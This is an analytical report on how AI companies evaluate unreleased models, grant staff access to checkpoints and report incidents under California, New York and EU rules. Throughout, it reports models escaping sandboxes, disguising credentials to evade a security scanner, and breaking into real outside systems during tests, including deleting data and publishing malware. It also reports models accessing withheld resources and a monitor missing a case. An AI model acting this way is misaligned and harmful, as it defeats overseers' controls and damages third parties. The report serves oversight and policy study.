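The sixfold buffer was also difficult to establish. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict how a model would perform with six times the effective compute. It relied instead on rough predictions and past observations. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. A buffer protects least against abilities that appear suddenly, as some did in the experiments on small models.

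Early testing can also raise false alarms about models that will never become dangerous. The company may then waste weeks of expert time and delay a release unnecessarily. A smaller buffer reduces this waste but makes a late warning more likely.

Testing only the final model avoids the need to predict. But if the expert trials take four weeks, the company must either delay a finished product by a month or shorten the trials. By then its own staff may have used the model for weeks. This approach is especially unsuitable for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires safeguards during development.

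OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is a well-known example of the opposite problem. OpenAI tested a "near-final" checkpoint for dangerous capabilities, then released a later one. Zvi Mowshowitz complained at the time, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that the published results did not describe the model customers received, and critics considered the tested version weaker. OpenAI replied that both versions had the same base model and that the later training had brought only small improvements, such as better instruction following, so the earlier results still applied. That may be correct, but a model that follows instructions better may also be more likely to finish a long and dangerous task. OpenAI could have measured the difference by repeating some of the tests on the released version.

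Companies still rely on tests of earlier checkpoints, though they sometimes explain better how those checkpoints differ from the released model, as Anthropic did for the expert trials of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. For Astra, OpenAI published hacking results from a configuration that is less restricted than the default and available only to approved defenders, so at least some of its published scores probably do not understate what ordinary customers can get.

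The two designs work best together. The company can start the slow expert trials on an early checkpoint, then use quick tests to check whether the release candidate has improved enough to require another round. In the earlier example, experts thought the danger began at 80 marks and the company set its alarm at 60. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 50 in the slow trials, and the quick tests suggest the release candidate would score about 15 marks more. The projected score of 65 is above the alarm, so the company should repeat the trials before release. This works only if the quick tests are not saturated.

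### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify which of the two criteria Astra might meet.

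In its announcement, OpenAI cited internal evaluations "over the past few days" that had shown significant advances in programming and hacking, as well as assessments of the model by experts. It reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. It called the evaluations preliminary, gave no scores, and did not say who the experts were or what they had done. The stated trigger was therefore an early formal result backed by expert judgement, rather than a chance discovery by a member of staff.

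It is unclear why OpenAI ran those evaluations that week. They may already have been scheduled, or someone may have seen Astra do something alarming. Staff had reason to think Astra was unusually capable. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had announced on 2 August that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each. But skill at mathematics is only indirect evidence of skill at hacking, and no public account describes an informal hacking test of Astra before the evaluations.

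#### Safeguards before the determination

OpenAI acted without waiting for a determination. On 7 August it said it was restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthening protection of its weights and pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It had also begun monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote, "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*).

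On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

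Only some of this was a response to the finding about Astra. OpenAI also cited a separate incident in which its agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and later said the two-week pause had followed that incident. The clearest direct effect of the 7 August finding was on monitoring. OpenAI already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. It then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

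The wording on 18 August was still that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI had decided to take precautions but had not yet made its final determination. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported instead that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk.

#### The evidence on 1 September

On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. By then the company had published much more specific evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far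 less text. During the test it also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in difficult targets. They are less complete evidence that it meets the threshold's exact wording, which refers to "many" critical systems, because the examples OpenAI described on 1 September cover only a few products.

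OpenAI had restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after implementing the new security requirements. It planned to release Astra soon, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work. The determination therefore mainly set the safeguards required for development and release, without stopping either.

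#### What "cannot rule out" changes

OpenAI can apply safeguards on early evidence, before it determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its governance framework says that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model required them. As it became harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

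Waiting for proof that the model has crossed the threshold can be a mistake. Let p be the probability that it has, C the cost of taking precautions now, and L the expected harm those precautions would prevent if it has. Acting early is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or p > C ÷ L. If the harm prevented is 50 times the cost of the precautions, the company should act at any probability above 2%. OpenAI's precautions delayed research and required extra computing. These drawbacks were considerable, but a stolen or uncontrolled model at this level could do far more damage.

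Deciding that a threshold "cannot be ruled out" still takes judgement, however, and the company can set its own standard of proof. If its tests are saturated, it may be unable to rule out the threshold for any new model, and the phrase will no longer distinguish between models. The company may also accept weak evidence as enough to rule the threshold out. It could limit this freedom by writing down beforehand which results would rule out a threshold and treating any other result as a reason to apply the safeguards.

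The rule also applies only once the company has asked whether it can rule out a threshold. OpenAI had already spent several days evaluating Astra when it reached its conclusion. An engineer with one working attack in week 14 may have good reason to think that the company cannot rule out a threshold, but the published frameworks don't require anyone to consider the matter until another trigger starts the evaluation.

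## Deciding who may use a checkpoint before it is fully evaluated

In the invented training run, several hundred staff start using the model in week 18, but the company has no full expert report on any checkpoint until week 20. Somebody has to decide whether those staff may use the model before then. A company that worries only about its customers might allow it without much thought, because no customer can reach the model yet.

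### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, explains why it would be a mistake to test AI models only shortly before release. Testing a product shortly before sale works well for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

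METR describes three ways a model could lead to harm. An attacker could steal the weights and misuse the model. This risk begins as soon as the weights exist and continues even if everyone stops using the model, so METR considers training harder to undo than deployment. Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, without the public knowing that it exists. Finally, a model used inside the company could pursue goals that its developers did not intend. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and METR thinks some of this could happen even during training.

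Most public evidence since then concerns a milder form of the third route than METR described. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI have done real damage before release, but they were trying to finish tasks people had given them.

METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, but to start earlier and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked them to secure their weights before developing more powerful models, and to monitor what staff and models do inside the company.

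These proposals matter more if companies stop releasing their best models. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about reserving future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from malicious customers but leave all three of METR's routes open. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Delaying at that point is sensible because the model has no trained weights to steal until pretraining begins.

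### At once, to a few people or after a review

Access to a checkpoint covers both who may prompt it and what it can reach. An engineer who chats with a checkpoint on a sealed-off computer can learn a lot at little risk. If the engineer connects it to the company's code and messages, its mistakes can affect everyone at the company. A company can therefore let more people use a checkpoint while limiting what it can reach. OpenAI did part of this in August 2026, when it cut Astra's access to networks and tools.

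Companies have three basic ways to open a checkpoint to staff.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | Many kinds of work bring problems to light quickly | A serious fault can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts |
| To a small group | The company can watch closely and withdraw access easily | The group may never do the kind of work that causes trouble |
| After a review | The company can catch obvious faults before anyone relies on the model | The review covers only situations that its designers thought of |

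A company can combine these methods, for instance by holding a review, giving 20 people access for two weeks and then opening the model to everyone. Each step takes time, though, and staff who have heard that the new model is much better will want it immediately.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic set aside 24 hours to assess the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before letting staff use it widely. It had not previously held this kind of review before wide internal use. Early indications in training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems once staff began using it.

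Anthropic ran about a dozen assessments in parallel to fit them into a day. One replayed real coding prompts from Anthropic staff. The results were good enough that the company opened the first early version for use on 24 February 2026.

The review was narrower than METR had asked for. METR wanted companies to find out what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, while Anthropic mainly checked how the model would behave. Good behaviour is reassuring about accidents on the company's own servers, but it gives less protection if someone steals the model, because the thief could retrain it.

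Staff went on to use the model for many tasks, including research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic therefore could not rely on restricted access alone to rule any of them out.

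Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop an evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Other incidents involved leaks or searches for login details, and several times the model accessed resources that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.

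Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave staff access to them. The most concerning behaviours appeared only in later, monitored use. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and believes the final version is much better.

A longer review might not have helped much. The first review missed these behaviours partly because they were rare, which a company can address by running more tests. The harder problem was probably that the tests weren't realistic enough. Anthropic's automated audits could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the behaviours occurred, and repeating a test won't reveal a behaviour if the test never creates the circumstances that lead to it.

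Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests that isolated the model's propensities. These results were easy to misread, because staff gave the new model harder work and more access and checked on it less often, so its rare mistakes could do more damage. Anthropic compares it with an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A reviewer therefore has to consider what staff will do with a new model, as well as whether it behaves better than the old one.

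Anthropic considered the risk manageable but found the surprise worrying as a precedent. The *Alignment Risk Update* also reports errors that Anthropic found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. Anthropic did not think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

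### Restriction against discovery

Anthropic recognises that restricting access limits the damage a faulty model can do, but also reduces the variety of use that revealed the faults in Mythos Preview. Access also led to discoveries about the model's abilities, such as Nicholas Carlini's attacks on real software.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. Monitoring catches half of these cases, and the company takes a day to withdraw access after the first case is caught. Each staff member gives the model 50 tasks a day.

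| | 20 staff | 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful cases per day | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average time until monitoring catches one | 20 days | About 5 hours |
| Average number of cases up to that point | 2 | 2 |
| Further cases while the company withdraws access | 0.1 | 10 |

On average, both groups see two harmful cases by the time monitoring catches one. The larger group then has ten more while the company reacts. Starting with the smaller group avoids most of the damage, but the company learns about the fault almost three weeks later. If the company could withdraw access within five minutes instead of a day, the larger group would have almost no further cases, and the company would have much less reason to start small. The number of people a company can safely give access to therefore depends heavily on how fast it can withdraw that access.

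This calculation assumes that both groups do the same mix of work. If the model misbehaves only when it manages large computing jobs, and none of the 20 people run such jobs, they could use it for a year without seeing the problem. Choosing the 20 from different teams would help more than taking the first volunteers. The calculation also assumes that the company can tolerate every case. If a single case could destroy the company's research or reach the public, two are too many, and the company has to limit what the model can access before anyone uses it.

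### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI first gave a small group of staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model, which had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry, soon behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

One failure occurred during an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being tested found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest instructions told participants to post them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on the website.

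OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries credited the model's idea. The leak seems to have done little harm, but it shows that limiting a model to a few users does not necessarily keep its actions inside the company, and that pausing the model afterwards cannot undo them.

On another task, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole is not. A monitor that approves or blocks one action at a time may therefore miss the problem.

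OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then.

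One of the cases judged minor may have been more serious. The model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on one machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. The replay also used failures OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new ones, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that a company must also watch the model closely and be able to withdraw it.

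Both companies learned about these faults by monitoring people's use of the models. OpenAI's approach had the advantage that fewer people were relying on the model when the company had to withdraw access.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

Restricting staff use would not have prevented the most serious incidents that came to light in July 2026, because they happened during formal evaluations.

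In early July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI did not plan to release, was mainly responsible. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, the day after one of its internal services failed, and later called it a "warning shot".

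Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own hacking evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that three models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises run with an outside partner, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

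In a later assessment, Anthropic described the damage in more detail:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen login details to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems, but stopped when it realised that they were real.

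In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abandon its task. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Such incidents were rare. The three from July came from six of about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. But four of the six runs repeated one exercise and attacked the same target, so the rate depends heavily on which exercises a company runs and how often.

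#### What the models appeared to believe

Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought everything was a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the session with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

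Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that let it continue. It did not find that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both explanations can be right, since isolation would have prevented the damage without making the models more careful.

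#### Testing as a source of risk

These incidents complicate METR's advice to test earlier. To find out what a model can do, testers remove its refusals, give it tools and time, and tell it to attack something. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Good elicitation therefore lets a model do a great deal of damage. Early testing is still better than late testing, but the company has to build a secure place to do it before it knows how capable the model is.

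Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that the companies had not deployed internal safeguards. Gioino reports that Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but did not name one. Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off when measuring a model's full ability, and they can compensate with stronger isolation. Companies have much less reason to leave safeguards off when staff use the model for everyday work.

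Anthropic has changed how it tests and monitors later models. Its earlier pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. Anthropic now includes such exercises. It has also set conditions that partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without safeguards against hacking.

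In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens did so reliably, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A company that relies on this second kind of monitor when it opens a checkpoint to staff may overestimate its protection.

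The January incident took place shortly before the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not yet know about it. If Anthropic had known, the reviewers could have included a similar exercise. A review before staff use can draw only on failures the company has already noticed, which is a strong reason to search the records of old evaluations before giving staff access to a new model.

### OpenAI's stages of access

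OpenAI published more general rules in November 2026. They divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 gives a full summary.

| Stage | Use | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use the model in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside the isolated systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
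| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI considers letting staff use a model a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for example, is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others recreate past sessions from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to see how the new model would behave.

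OpenAI staff get the same filters against hacking and biological weapons as the public. By default, staff using Codex must also have a program called Auto-Review check the model's actions and refer risky ones to them. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

The tests described for this step mainly concern the model's behaviour, whereas METR asked for tests of dangerous capability. The filters partly make up for this, because a company that applies them to every model from the first day of staff use has less need to know beforehand whether a particular model could help with a weapon, but they do not address theft of the model.

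#### Containing a model during research

The rules for research are stricter in some ways than those for staff use, because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Researchers may also run it on a scale that ordinary users never do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid mathematics. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

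An escape on 20 September shows why these layers matter. An agent in a training task that involved searching for information exploited a configuration fault and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the task two and a half hours after that. In August, it had set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. If that limit applied here, staff missed it by about two hours.

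OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, through a central system called Control Room that doesn't depend on each researcher's own code. This would have saved little time in September, when the delay seems to have come mostly before anyone gave the order. More relevantly, the system now stops the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

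These rules cover much more than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. But people still decide whether a model has passed its review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Those reviewers will face the same pressure as anyone else who has to keep a better model from colleagues who want to use it.

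The rules are also stricter about what a checkpoint can reach than about which researchers may try it. Under them, the week 14 engineer could probably still test the checkpoint before any review, as long as they stayed inside the isolated systems. Monitoring would cover the session and might leave a useful record. But a monitor designed to detect escapes and disobedience would probably not raise an alarm when a model writes a working attack because an engineer asked for one, so the company would still depend on the engineer to report it.

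## What must be disclosed about unreleased models, and when

Suppose the week 14 engineer does report the attack, and the hacking team confirms it. Whether the company must then tell governments or the public depends on laws in California, New York and the European Union, and on several voluntary promises. Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model, assesses a risk or has an incident, not when an engineer notices an ability in a checkpoint.

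| Rule | Status | When a report is due | Who receives it | Does an informal finding count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Every three months on internal use; 15 days after discovery of an incident | State emergency office | Only if it enters a risk assessment or reveals an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Every three months on internal use; 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | State financial regulator | As in California, but it can start the 72 hours |
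| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Before release; 2 to 15 days for a serious incident | European AI Office | Only as part of a risk assessment or incident |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No set date | A committee of the company's board | Possibly, through monitoring during training |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | 30 days after a determination about an internal model | The public | Only if it leads to a determination |

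### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (archived text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties described here fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. "Deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, so a company can give a model to thousands of its own staff without publishing the report.

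Under a separate rule for internal use, a large developer must confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

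If the hacking team revises its risk assessment because of the engineer's attack, the state may learn about it up to three months later. If nobody assesses the attack, the company has no assessment of it to summarise for the state. A large developer can't ignore the risks of internal use, because it must publish a framework describing how it assesses them, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer doesn't follow it. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides what evidence its assessments must consider.

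A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
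- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The last kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

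A model that writes a working attack because an engineer asked for one fits none of these categories. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner, comes closer to fitting one. It got around a control during a task that was not designed to provoke deception. But it told the user what it was doing, and OpenAI could argue that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

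### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the text matches California's, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

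The main difference is the deadline for incidents. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its official conclusion. An engineer's saved chat showing a model deceiving its monitors could be enough to start the 72 hours. Lawyers may argue about whether the developer "learns" something as soon as one employee does, but the rule at least makes that employee's knowledge relevant.

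New York also has more control over reports on internal use. A developer can propose a schedule other than every three months, but the office must agree to it. The maximum penalty is $3 million for violations after the first. The office can also write further rules, including ones that require more reporting, which could cover significant informal findings. But the current law is no stricter than California's about reporting surprising abilities.

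### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that the Act doesn't explicitly settle whether this requirement covers internal use. The Code of Practice is clearer because it defines "use" to include use by the company itself. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess.

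Signatories must report to the European AI Office how they have used a model, including any part it played in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They must also justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe their security measures. These requirements are more specific than any in the American laws, but the report is due before the model goes on the European market, so a company that keeps a model internal may never have to file one.

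The Code does require signatories to run lighter evaluations during development, at points they choose, such as a certain amount of training computation or a stage of development. Signatories' open-ended testing may resemble an engineer's informal probing, but the Code covers only testing that forms part of the company's risk assessment. It doesn't require staff to report what they find on their own.

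Serious incidents must be reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Code binds only its signatories, but other developers must still show that they comply with the Act.

### Capable models below the compute limit

The California and New York laws both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so most of them were probably not frontier models under either law.

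A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the limit, but its duties to report incidents and summarise internal risks cover only its frontier models. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. If a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then, using better algorithms, a more capable one with 5 × 10²⁵, these duties apply only to the weaker model.

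The limit may also leave out early checkpoints. If a company plans to use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a checkpoint two-thirds of the way through has used exactly 10²⁶, which is not "greater than" the limit. A court might reject this literal reading, since both laws refer to risks from development as well as use. But neither law has a rule for checkpoints from unfinished runs.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn that a large model exists before training has finished, but the notice doesn't cover what staff have found the model can do.

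California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It could suggest lowering the limit or covering any model more capable than the developer's public ones, though outsiders would find the second harder to check.

### The White House Accord and other federal arrangements

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements call SpaceX. The signatories made four commitments:

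1. Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The words "during training" cover checkpoints that staff have only just begun to try. The detailed account in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives no compute limit for the Accord. A company could reasonably treat an engineer's working attack as part of monitoring a model's capabilities. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the Accord sets no deadline for reporting a particular finding even to the board.

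The Accord is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

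Other federal arrangements have similar limits. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees. Because the examination is timed to a release, the order does little for a model that stays internal. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was not publishing a voluntary framework it had discussed with the companies, so outsiders can't easily judge what they agreed to.

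In October, the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents and rogue behaviour, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (as quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force took its first action because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Through these reports, the government may learn of events involving unreleased models that would never count as critical safety incidents under state law. But the instruction covers what models do, so it would not obviously apply to an ability that an engineer deliberately drew out.

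### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a more specific promise about internal models, and critics have questioned whether the company kept it. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after its 24-hour review. Version 3.0 of the policy is dated the same day. Anthropic published the model's system card and a separate account of its alignment risks on 7 April, 42 days later.

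The online post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* quotes the two rules then in force on when Anthropic had to publish a risk discussion. The first applied when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. The second gave it 30 days to publish one after "determining" that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

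#### Whether Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline

The case against Anthropic rests mainly on the company's own description of the model. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misaligned behaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and that the model could significantly affect its earlier risk assessment. Staff were using the model widely for research, and its attempts to get around restrictions seemed more worrying than anything Anthropic had described in its public models. If these facts amount to significant added risk, the policy applied, and the 42 days exceeded its 30-day limit.

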